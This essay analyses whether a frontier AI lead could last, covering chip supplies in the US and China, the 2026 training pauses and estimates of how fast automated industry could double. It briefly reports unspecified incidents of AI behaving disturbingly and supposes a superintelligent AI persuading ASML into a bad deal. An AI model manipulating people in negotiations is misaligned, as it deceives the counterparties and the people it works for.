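A company can make its best model harder to copy by keeping it to itself. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers and have fewer clues about how it works, but the company loses sales. Better security would cost much less, and the law already requires some of it. Astral Codex Ten points out that SB 53, a California AI safety law, makes large developers report how they protect their model weights from theft.

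Epoch thinks computing power matters more than anything else in keeping a company at the frontier. More chips allow more experiments, larger models and more users. Export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips in China may therefore extend the lead for the next two or three years.

If AI takes over AI research, the company with the most chips will also have the most researchers, and its unpublished discoveries will be much harder for rivals to copy than a published method. In April 2026, Epoch thought the gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years.

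### Does acceleration stretch the lead or close it?

Suppose the leader's AI research suddenly goes ten times faster than normal for a year, then returns to normal speed. The rival starts six months behind and goes through the same acceleration six months later.

| Months since the leader's acceleration began | How far the rival is behind, in years of normal progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 |
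| 12 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.5 |

In this example, the rival is always six months behind on the calendar, but the technology gap grows tenfold, to five years, and then disappears almost as quickly. The leader has the full five-year advantage for only six months. Kokotajlo's argument is mainly about the middle of this table, and Davidson's is about the end.

The calendar lead might change, though. If the rival had fewer chips and needed two years to make the same ten years of progress, it would finish 18 months after the leader instead of six. When the leader finished, the rival would still have seven and a half years of progress to make. If the rival could instead copy enough to make the ten years of progress in nine months, it would finish only three months after the leader.

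How long a lead lasts also depends on how completely the leader's progress levels off. If software reaches a hard limit, a rival that keeps going will eventually reach it too. If the leader instead keeps improving at several times its old speed, a six-month lead will still equal several years of normal progress, even after the rival's own acceleration.

A milder version of this may already be happening. thezvi wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

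### Would the leader's AI build factories abroad?

Davidson thinks that new technology might spread to other countries even if they couldn't copy the leader's AI. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that AI able to do mental work would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their AI's work abroad. For example, their AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots there. The American government could ban such sales, but this would cost the companies a lot of money and might send customers to Chinese AI companies. Kokotajlo agreed in the 2025 exchange that many of the machines would be built abroad, but compared them to the railways and factories that European colonisers built overseas,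 which didn't stop the Europeans from dominating. He expects the leading company to keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell only inferior ones. Much would then depend on whether the host country could take control of the factories and keep them running without the leader's AI. Davidson's argument also seems weaker for China than for Germany, because the American government would have much stronger reasons to block sales to its main rival.

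### How the 2026 pauses affect the lead

American AI companies paused some training and withheld some models in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some form of slowdown after AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways in several incidents, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Neither the Trump administration nor the Chinese government seems willing to accept one.

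Withholding finished models can make the lead look smaller than it is. Suppose American companies finish their models six months before Chinese companies finish equally good ones, but wait six months to release them, while Chinese companies release theirs immediately. The two countries will then release equally good models at the same time, even though the American companies' unreleased models are six months ahead.

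But Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk suggests that following American companies might be worth about six months of progress to China. If Chinese companies lost that progress, the gap between released models would return to six months and the gap between internal ones would grow to a year. The real effect would probably be smaller, since delaying a release doesn't stop spying or the sharing of ideas between researchers.

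Pausing training loses more of the lead because it slows the leader's own progress. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing or automated research to use up some, but probably not all, of the American lead. Each further step in AI takes several times more computing than the last, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress. If a tenfold advantage in computing gives a lead of one to two years, halving American computing would shorten the country's lead by roughly four to seven months.

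That would be most of the current lead, but it might not put China in front. As China got closer, it would have less to copy and need to make more of its own discoveries to overtake. Epoch adds that catching up makes it easier to move ahead later, so a long pause would be riskier than a short one. The safety laws American states have passed so far are much less demanding than a pause. Astral Codex Ten estimates that such rules might add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

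By late November 2026, the pauses hadn't obviously helped Chinese developers catch up. Tom's Hardware reports that the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47. It is hard to tell how much the pauses mattered, because restrictions on chip rental and on training on American models' outputs were tightening around the same time.

During a software explosion, the gap between companies' internal models would probably matter most, because companies would use those models to do their research. For factories, the models available to manufacturers would matter more. An American company that kept its best AI for research might get further ahead of China in software while American manufacturers were still using models no better than those available to Chinese manufacturers.

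## Chips as the link between a software lead and industrial scale

A software explosion would run on AI chips that already exist, while an industrial explosion would need new ones for the AI workers and robots it added. A large stock of chips helps the country with better models at first, but how long that advantage lasts depends on who can make more chips. For now the United States and its allies make far more AI chips than China, although China has the larger manufacturing industry overall.

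### How many AI chips each side has

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, began shipping in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This leaves out memory, networking and software, and probably makes Chinese chips look better than they are. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

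Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to show that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That ratio of roughly seven to one is well below the 16 to one that 80,000 Hours gives. Counting chips by location and by owner can produce different ratios because American companies own data centres abroad. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

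The estimates for China agree fairly well. Two ChinaTalk analysts estimated the country's compute, one by counting chips and the other by adding up the work that Chinese companies do with them, and compared results only at the end. The second analyst, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, admits that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a lower total, partly because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The yearly output figures come from Epoch AI, with Google's taken from Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

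| What the estimate covers | Method | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock, end of 2025 | Legal imports, domestic output and smuggling | About 2 million | Epoch AI |
| Computing power available to China | Chips in China plus rented Western ones | About 2.7 million | ChinaTalk |
| Computing power available to China | Adding up the workloads | About 2.8 million | ChinaTalk |
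| Huawei's output, 2026 | 1.5 million chips, from a count of each source of memory | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 5.9 million chips, weighted by performance | 23 million | Epoch AI |
| Google's chips, third quarter of 2026 | Shipments by its supplier Broadcom | 2 million | Epoch AI |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Google received more than twice as much computing power in one quarter as Huawei will make all year. Huawei's output is only part of China's total, because other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips. But those companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

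### What holds back Chinese production

China is short of both the processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that an AI chip combines. The processors do the calculations, and the HBM feeds them data quickly enough to keep them busy.

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produces Huawei's processors. TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for comparable or better processors, according to Rhodium Group. Even so, Rhodium thinks China could make enough processors for anywhere from 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. The number depends on how many of the processors work and how much of the capacity goes to AI instead of phones.

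Memory is the tighter limit. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch expects in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Epoch also modelled an implausibly generous case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, and Huawei's output still reached only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

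Lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, sets a longer-term limit. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese replacements for ASML's machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to work around this limit by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

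### Imports and electricity

Legal imports could raise China's supply much faster than new Chinese factories could. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 but more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that licence applicants must certify that total shipments to China won't exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that three million H200s would be more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

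According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, equal to more than a quarter of Huawei's expected output for the year. But Tom's Hardware reported around May that none had shipped. American rules required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware abroad.

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It used two methods:

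- The first starts with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or to China, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gives about 530,000.
- The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each probably sells. It gives about 700,000.

The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. Trade records also suggest a lot of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

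Electricity does not limit China's AI computing. Rhodium expects the country to have enough by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure, partly because its coal plants stand idle more than half the time. Huawei's hardware uses about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same work, so those data centres would do only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needed for 15 million H100-equivalents at a little over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 110 gigawatts could still run about 160 million of them, some 80 times China's stock at the end of 2025.

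One site shows the imbalance on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports plans for a site of about one gigawatt in the same region. Filling that site with as many chips per megawatt as Horinger has would take more than half of Huawei's chip output for 2026.

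The United States can get chips, but Rhodium expects permits, equipment shortages and long waits for grid connections to limit new power supplies through 2030.

### How long it takes to add capacity

A country that wants more AI chips needs chipmaking tools, a chip factory (or fab) to house them, several months of production, and a data centre with power. The last row of the table is a plan and the memory figures are estimates, but the other times give some idea of how long each step takes compared with the others.

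| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a new kind of lithography machine | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, from the first prototypes in 2006 to mass production of chips in 2019 | 13 years |
| Build and start up a fab | TSMC's first fab in Arizona, April 2021 to late 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Switch existing memory lines to HBM | The Chinese memory maker CXMT, from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026 | 1 year |
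| Make chips in an existing fab | From starting an HBM wafer to a finished Ascend chip | 5 months |
| Install chips in an existing building | The first 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus data centre, 2024 | 4 months |
| Build a large new data centre | DeepSeek's planned site, from the first reports in summer 2026 to partial operation | About 1½ years |

AI could shorten the parts that consist mostly of thinking, such as designing chips and working out why some of them fail. Finding the causes of failures could be very valuable to China. In Rhodium's scenarios, raising the share of processors that work from the lowest level to 50 per cent multiplies output by about 2½ without any new machines. AI could also improve production schedules, because wafers spend months in a fab and are idle for part of that time, waiting for the next machine. And it could prepare permit applications in minutes, though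 officials would still have to approve them.

Other steps involve physical processes that better planning barely affects. Concrete has to set, chemicals need time to deposit and etch each layer, and engineers have to run a new machine for a while to learn how its parts wear. Robots could eventually build fabs much faster, but someone would first have to build the robots.

If AI and robots made fab construction five times faster, in line with Kokotajlo's wartime comparison, a fab like TSMC's would take about eight months to build. Making the chips would take another five months and installing them four more, for a total of 17 months, almost three times as long as a six-month model lead.

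A leader that needs chips quickly would do better to take over existing capacity. TSMC also makes chips for phones and ordinary computers, and could switch some of those lines to AI. Memory would soon become a problem, though. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia already uses 52 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, so even if it got all the rest, its supply wouldn't quite double. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists packaging, which joins the memory to the processors, as another input under strain.

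### How many AI workers can a stock of chips run?

The number of AI workers depends on the chips, how well the software uses them, and how much computing each worker needs:

workers = chips × (operations per second × share in use) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second for each worker)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half for research and development. Take that half, 850,000. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The other numbers here are assumptions:

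- The software keeps a tenth of this capacity busy, which leaves 200 trillion operations per second.
- The model needs 200 billion operations per token, so each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second.
- One AI worker uses 100 tokens per second, so each chip runs ten workers.

OpenAI could then run 8.5 million AI workers if it used none of these chips for experiments. It could run only 850,000 if each token took ten times as much computing.

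If the software becomes three times as efficient, about a year's progress at the recent pace, the same chips can run 25.5 million workers. If AI research makes three years of progress in one year, as in Davidson's central estimate, they can run about 230 million. To get the same increase from hardware, OpenAI would need another 22 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Nvidia will make in all of 2026. No chipmaker could deliver that many to one company in a year, so a software lead could give a country a far larger AI workforce before any new fab opened.

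The gain would multiply the American lead in chips. With equally good software, the United States could run about seven times as many AI workers as China. If it were six months ahead in software, and software was improving 27-fold a year, each of its chips would do about five times as much work, so it could run about 36 times as many. When China caught up in software, the ratio would fall back to seven.

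For running factories, though, the ratio may matter less than whether China has enough chips. On the assumptions above, all of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents could run about 20 million AI workers. After a 27-fold gain in efficiency, they could run about 540 million, far more than the number of people who work in its factories. Extra AI researchers could keep looking for new ideas, but a production line that already has a good AI supervisor probably gains little from adding more. Reducing the computing needed per AI worker would therefore help China use its factories, even if it stayed well behind in research.

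### Could an AI leader replace or outbid ASML and TSMC?

Kokotajlo thinks a leader with superintelligent AI could build its own versions of ASML's machines within six months, while Davidson thinks ASML could wait and deal with the runner-up. Davidson added that many other companies in the chip supply chain have monopolies about as strong as TSMC's, so the leader might have to bypass several of them. Any company it tried to bypass could also team up with the runner-up.

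Outbidding other customers seems much easier than replacing the suppliers. TSMC would probably make more AI chips and fewer phone chips if somebody paid enough, but that wouldn't increase its total capacity. Buying ASML wouldn't quickly increase its output either, because ASML depends on other specialists, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes its mirrors. The Dutch government could also block the sale.

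ASML's threat to wait is stronger against a company than against a country. If OpenAI were first, the runner-up would probably be another American company, and ASML can't sell its best machines to Chinese companies. So the dispute would have more effect on which American company earned the profits than on whether the United States got the chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan might still use their position to demand a share of the leader's AI, which would spread the benefits among allies.

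China's attempts to catch up through spending and copying support Davidson's view that ASML's knowledge is hard to steal. The Chinese government has strong reasons to replace ASML and has put $47.5 billion into its latest chip investment fund. Rhodium says that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, now covers nearly every stage of chipmaking except lithography. China's record is weaker evidence about superintelligent AI, which might rediscover in weeks what took ASML's engineers years. Davidson agreed that the leader would have a better chance if its AI was very good at strategy and persuasion, since it might then talk ASML into a bad deal.

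Kokotajlo's six months for building the machines still looks too short. If half of the 13 years that ASML's machines took was physical work, that work would have to go 13 times faster to fit into six months, even if the thinking took no time. A leader that built the machines that quickly would need about five more months to make chips, assuming a fab was ready. Its first chips would arrive 11 months after it started, when a rival six months behind would have had its own superintelligence for five months.

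Kokotajlo could make a better argument, that the leader may not need new chips so soon. If better software can multiply the AI workforce many times on existing chips, the leader can spend its six months on robots and factories and deal with ASML and TSMC as usual. Robots and factories have more alternative suppliers than chips do. Chips would become a limit later, when there were many more robots to run.

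### If China closes the gap, or loses its imports

China could make many chips without catching up. Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is six to nine times China's whole stock at the end of 2025, but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

To catch up in chips, China would probably need its own advanced lithography machines, so a takeoff in the next few years would happen while the United States still had far more chips. If takeoff came in the late 2030s, China might by then be able to make chips as good as Nvidia's, and it could use its spare electricity and large manufacturing industry to install more of them than the United States. In that case, American companies would lose the extra experiments and AI researchers that help keep their models ahead, and China would have more AI workers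 to run its larger number of factories. The United States would need a software lead large enough to outweigh both.

If China still depended on foreign chips, its rivals could slow its industrial growth by cutting them off. Its factories wouldn't stop at once, because chips already in China would keep working. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. Better software could also let those chips do more work. If the number of robots doubled every year and they needed data-centre AI to direct them, a fixed stock of chips could direct them all as long as software efficiency at least doubled every year too. The cut-off would do much more damage if software had stopped improving.

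Robots need simpler chips as well, for jobs such as controlling motors and managing power. Rhodium says a humanoid robot might contain about 1,000 of them. China made 40 per cent of the world's older types of chip in 2025 and may have about half of the capacity by 2030, so it could still make robot bodies under an embargo on advanced chips, but the embargo would limit how many of them could be controlled by a capable AI.

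An embargo on maintenance might be worse for China. Chinese fabs rely heavily on foreign tools, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to stop servicing the most advanced ones and to stop supplying spare parts. Rhodium expects that the machines would then deteriorate and eventually fail. China could lose some of its own chip production as well as its imports.

China could retaliate by withholding materials that other countries need to make chips and build data centres. It produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, used in fibre-optic cables, and nearly all the refined rare earths in the strongest magnets, used in both chipmaking tools and robots. New rare earth mines outside China take about eight years to develop on average. In Epoch's model, which covers only chips, China is 2.7 times as exposed to supply disruptions as the United States. But a ban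 on magnets could stop American companies from building robots even if they had all the chips they wanted. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) includes hardware limits in a wider model of when an early AI lead lasts.

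## How fast automated industry could multiply

Estimates of how long automated industry would take to double in size run from days to several years. They differ mostly in how much of the work they leave to people and how much new technology they assume. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, give one estimate for each of their three stages:

- AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, once.
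- Autonomous robot factories could then double about once a year at first.
- Nanotechnology, in which machines on an atomic scale do the building, could at most double every few days or weeks.

### Tenfold output from human workers

The tenfold figure comes from multiplying three gains. AI could direct manual workers so that the average worker performs as well as the best (about 2x). It could make every firm as well organised as the top ones (about 3x). People whose office jobs AI had taken over could also move to manual work (about 2x). These gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

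The estimate of a threefold gain from better organisation may be much too high. In the third part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, because the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error. A gain of about 17 per cent instead of threefold would reduce the total to a little under fivefold. Even that would require enough machines and materials for twice as many manual workers.

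### Two routes to a yearly doubling

Davidson and Hadshar derive the yearly figure for robot factories in two ways. Both assume today's machines and plenty of AI to run them.

One way to estimate how fast automated industry could multiply is to calculate how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital it used, so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make factories two to four times as productive. After allowing for construction times and for plants that run day and night, they estimate a year or less.

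Another way to estimate how fast automated industry could multiply is to ask how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

But robot makers spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, they would have to recover the cost of new factories in that year, which would raise the factory cost per robot tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar think this and the expense of building quickly would lengthen the doubling time to one or two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI might then bring it back to about a year.

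These are rough estimates, and the note's appendix concludes with an initial doubling time of "a few years" rather than months or decades. The robot calculation also depends heavily on today's wages. Even if a robot earns $240,000, building a second one still requires someone to mine the metal, generate the power and build the machine tools.

### Binder's calculation

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, counts these other needs industry by industry. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. He then applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

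An imaginary economy with only two industries, workshops and power stations, shows where such a rate comes from.

- Each workshop makes three units of equipment a year and needs one power station to run it.
- A new workshop takes one unit of equipment to build.
- A new power station takes two.

Adding a workshop and the power station it needs takes three units, which is what one workshop makes in a year. Ten workshops can therefore build ten more and their power stations in a year, so the economy doubles every year. If it built only workshops, it could make 30 in the first year, but they would have no power. If a power station took five units instead of two, each new workshop would need six units in total. The economy would then grow by 50 per cent a year and double in about 1.7 years.

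For hundreds of industries, the same condition is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x lists how much each industry makes in a year.
- Ax is what the industries use up, such as the steel that goes into machinery.
- Dx replaces whatever wears out.
- B is the stock of buildings and equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, so gBx is what the economy has to add to grow at the rate g.

Von Neumann's rate is the highest growth rate, g, at which some mix of industries can supply all its own needs. Binder finds that industry growing at this rate with American production methods would double in about a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. The table converts the underlying growth rates, from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, into doubling times. Its rows are cumulative.

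| What the calculation includes | Doubling time if plants keep today's hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night, except for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
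| Some output going to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The American economy grows far more slowly than automated industry could because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. They build few extra factories because they have few spare workers to run them.

Robot costs make surprisingly little difference to how quickly the economy doubles. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour. The economy takes much longer to double because the robot also needs a factory, materials and power, just as the workshops needed power stations. Binder claims in his article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, since in his technical series the same increase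 lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years with today's working hours.

Estimates for other rich countries are similar. Using less detailed data and assuming that labour is free, Binder finds doubling times of 1.3 years for the United States, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but told a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he expected its doubling time to be somewhat shorter because Chinese production relies more on labour and less on equipment.

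Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and another researcher with suggesting that they compare factories' output with their capital, and both estimates rely on official US figures for what industry produces and owns.

### Why the first doubling is slower

An economy can grow at von Neumann's rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and no real economy does. Suppose the imaginary economy starts with ten workshops but 100 power stations, because 90 of them supply homes and offices. The workshops still double every year, but the power stations take about 3.5 years to go from 100 to 200 because there are so few workshops at first. They take another 1.5 years to reach 400, and only about 1.2 more to reach 800.

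The American economy's current mix of output is far from the one that would grow fastest. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of output but would make up 17 per cent in that mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Hardly any autonomous robots exist yet, and the machine tools for making them are scarce.

Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AI becomes able to do human work. Electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again. It would grow slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. In the short run, he expects the prices of physical goods to rise as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. The number of people working in factories might increase during this period.

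These doubling times depend on how hard the country tries. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity could double in 2.4 years if plants ran day and night, the economy invested as much as it usefully could, and new equipment started working immediately. If the economy invested half its output and new equipment took six months to start working, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the next 2.3.

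Reusing existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months, because most are houses or are already used to make things people need. This estimate assumes that living standards stay the same, so a government willing to lower them might save more time. A country that already made more machinery and metals would also need less rebalancing.

Starting small delays growth less than one might expect. In a simpler model, Binder supposes that investors put 13 per cent of GDP a year into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output then doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve.

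### How quickly could factories turn out robots?

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) covers the early part of this buildout in more detail. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited. They assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots.

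They compare this with past cases where war suddenly raised demand for complicated goods. The last column below converts their annual figures into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
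| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small video-piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that such a shock could let producers of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones double their output every 10 to 16 months. Makers of four-legged robots, whose output is already growing faster, might double theirs every 5 to 8 months.

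Wartime examples can make doubling a whole industrial base look easier than it is. A car factory that switches to tanks already has workers, power and a supply of steel, and the country makes fewer cars as a result. An economy can't double everything by converting factories from one product to another. But robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies might try harder to remove obstacles to production.

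The first obstacle is the time it takes to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if cost doesn't matter. New plants in most Western countries take two years or more, but companies can convert an existing American car plant in 6 to 10 months.

Robot factories wouldn't need many workers. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

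Most robot parts, including cameras and batteries, are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers got the entire world supply, they could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared.

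Denain and Rivière think that if demand takes off at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. They also consider 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year likely and 300 to 500 million drones possible. Ten million humanoids working around the clock could put in as many hours as more than 40 million full-time workers.

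This is a reasonable guide to the first few years of a buildout directed by people. It offers little evidence about later growth, when robots could help build the next factories, or about how much time a superintelligent AI could save. Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years. He considers this broadly consistent with Epoch's figures, allowing for a delay while the first factories open.

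### How much faster could it get?

Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling is based on production methods that companies chose when labour was expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he looks for faster methods that companies use now or have used before. An automated mine doesn't need offices, a canteen or a payroll department. Equipment that lasts 30 years is also a poor investment if a cheaper machine that wears out sooner lets the economy grow faster.

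Older production methods can also allow faster growth. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery for each tonne of steel. If labour is almost free, the old mill may be the better design. The maximum growth rate that Binder calculates from American data has more than halved since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with machines. Combined with the other changes, letting each industry choose from the cheapest methods of several periods gives a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder is confident about removing offices, but much less confident about how cheaply companies could build short-lived equipment.

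Construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. Binder shows this with an economy that has a single industry:

g = a × e^(−gT)

Here a is the value of the new equipment a factory makes in a year divided by the factory's own value, and T is the delay in years before that equipment starts working.

| Equipment made each year, relative to the factory's value | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
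|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 3½ weeks | 3 months |

Making factories ten times as productive makes the economy grow only about four times as fast if construction still takes six months. In Kokotajlo's scenario, American industry would have to double every two and a half months. With a six-month construction time, each factory would then have to make about 18 times its own value every year. If construction took only one month, four or five times would be enough. A leader trying to grow this quickly would gain a lot from faster construction.

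Better technology could shorten both the delay and the doubling time. According to Forethought's note, output across the whole economy has to double about three times for costs to halve, while computer chips have improved far faster. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take about six months each and the three after that about three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years, but only if construction got faster as robots got cheaper.

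The proposed upper limit on how fast nanotechnology could multiply is based on animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But a rat grows by eating food that other living things have made. A machine that could rebuild an industrial economy would also have to obtain and refine its own materials, or rely on other machines to do so, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

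The estimates make quite different assumptions about technology:

| Estimate | Result | New technology it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, AI-directed workers | About tenfold output, once | AI that can direct manual work |
| Forethought, first robot factories | Doubling in about a year | AI that can run robots as well as people use their bodies, with today's physical technology |
| Binder, 2017 methods | Doubling in about a year, or under two with delays | AI that can do human work, with no further advances |
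| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, existing and older methods | Doubling in 4 to 8 months | The same |
| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Robots that can do most manual work, made in ordinary factories |
| Forethought, later robots | Growth rate doubles after 1 to 5 doublings | Steady improvements in robots and factories |
| Forethought, nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks at the very fastest | Tiny machines that can build almost anything |

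### What could hold it back

Some tasks may resist automation, but Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, which is more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. Binder thinks AI would probably have learned the last tasks by then. If people still had to do one task in four, production would run short of workers after only two doublings, and sooner if workers couldn't quickly learn the remaining jobs.

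Energy could slow growth more than metals could. Building enough energy supply for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants running day and night, Binder's technical series gives a doubling time of about 0.9 years with fossil fuels, 1.4 with nuclear power, and 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. These figures exclude construction delays. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable power.

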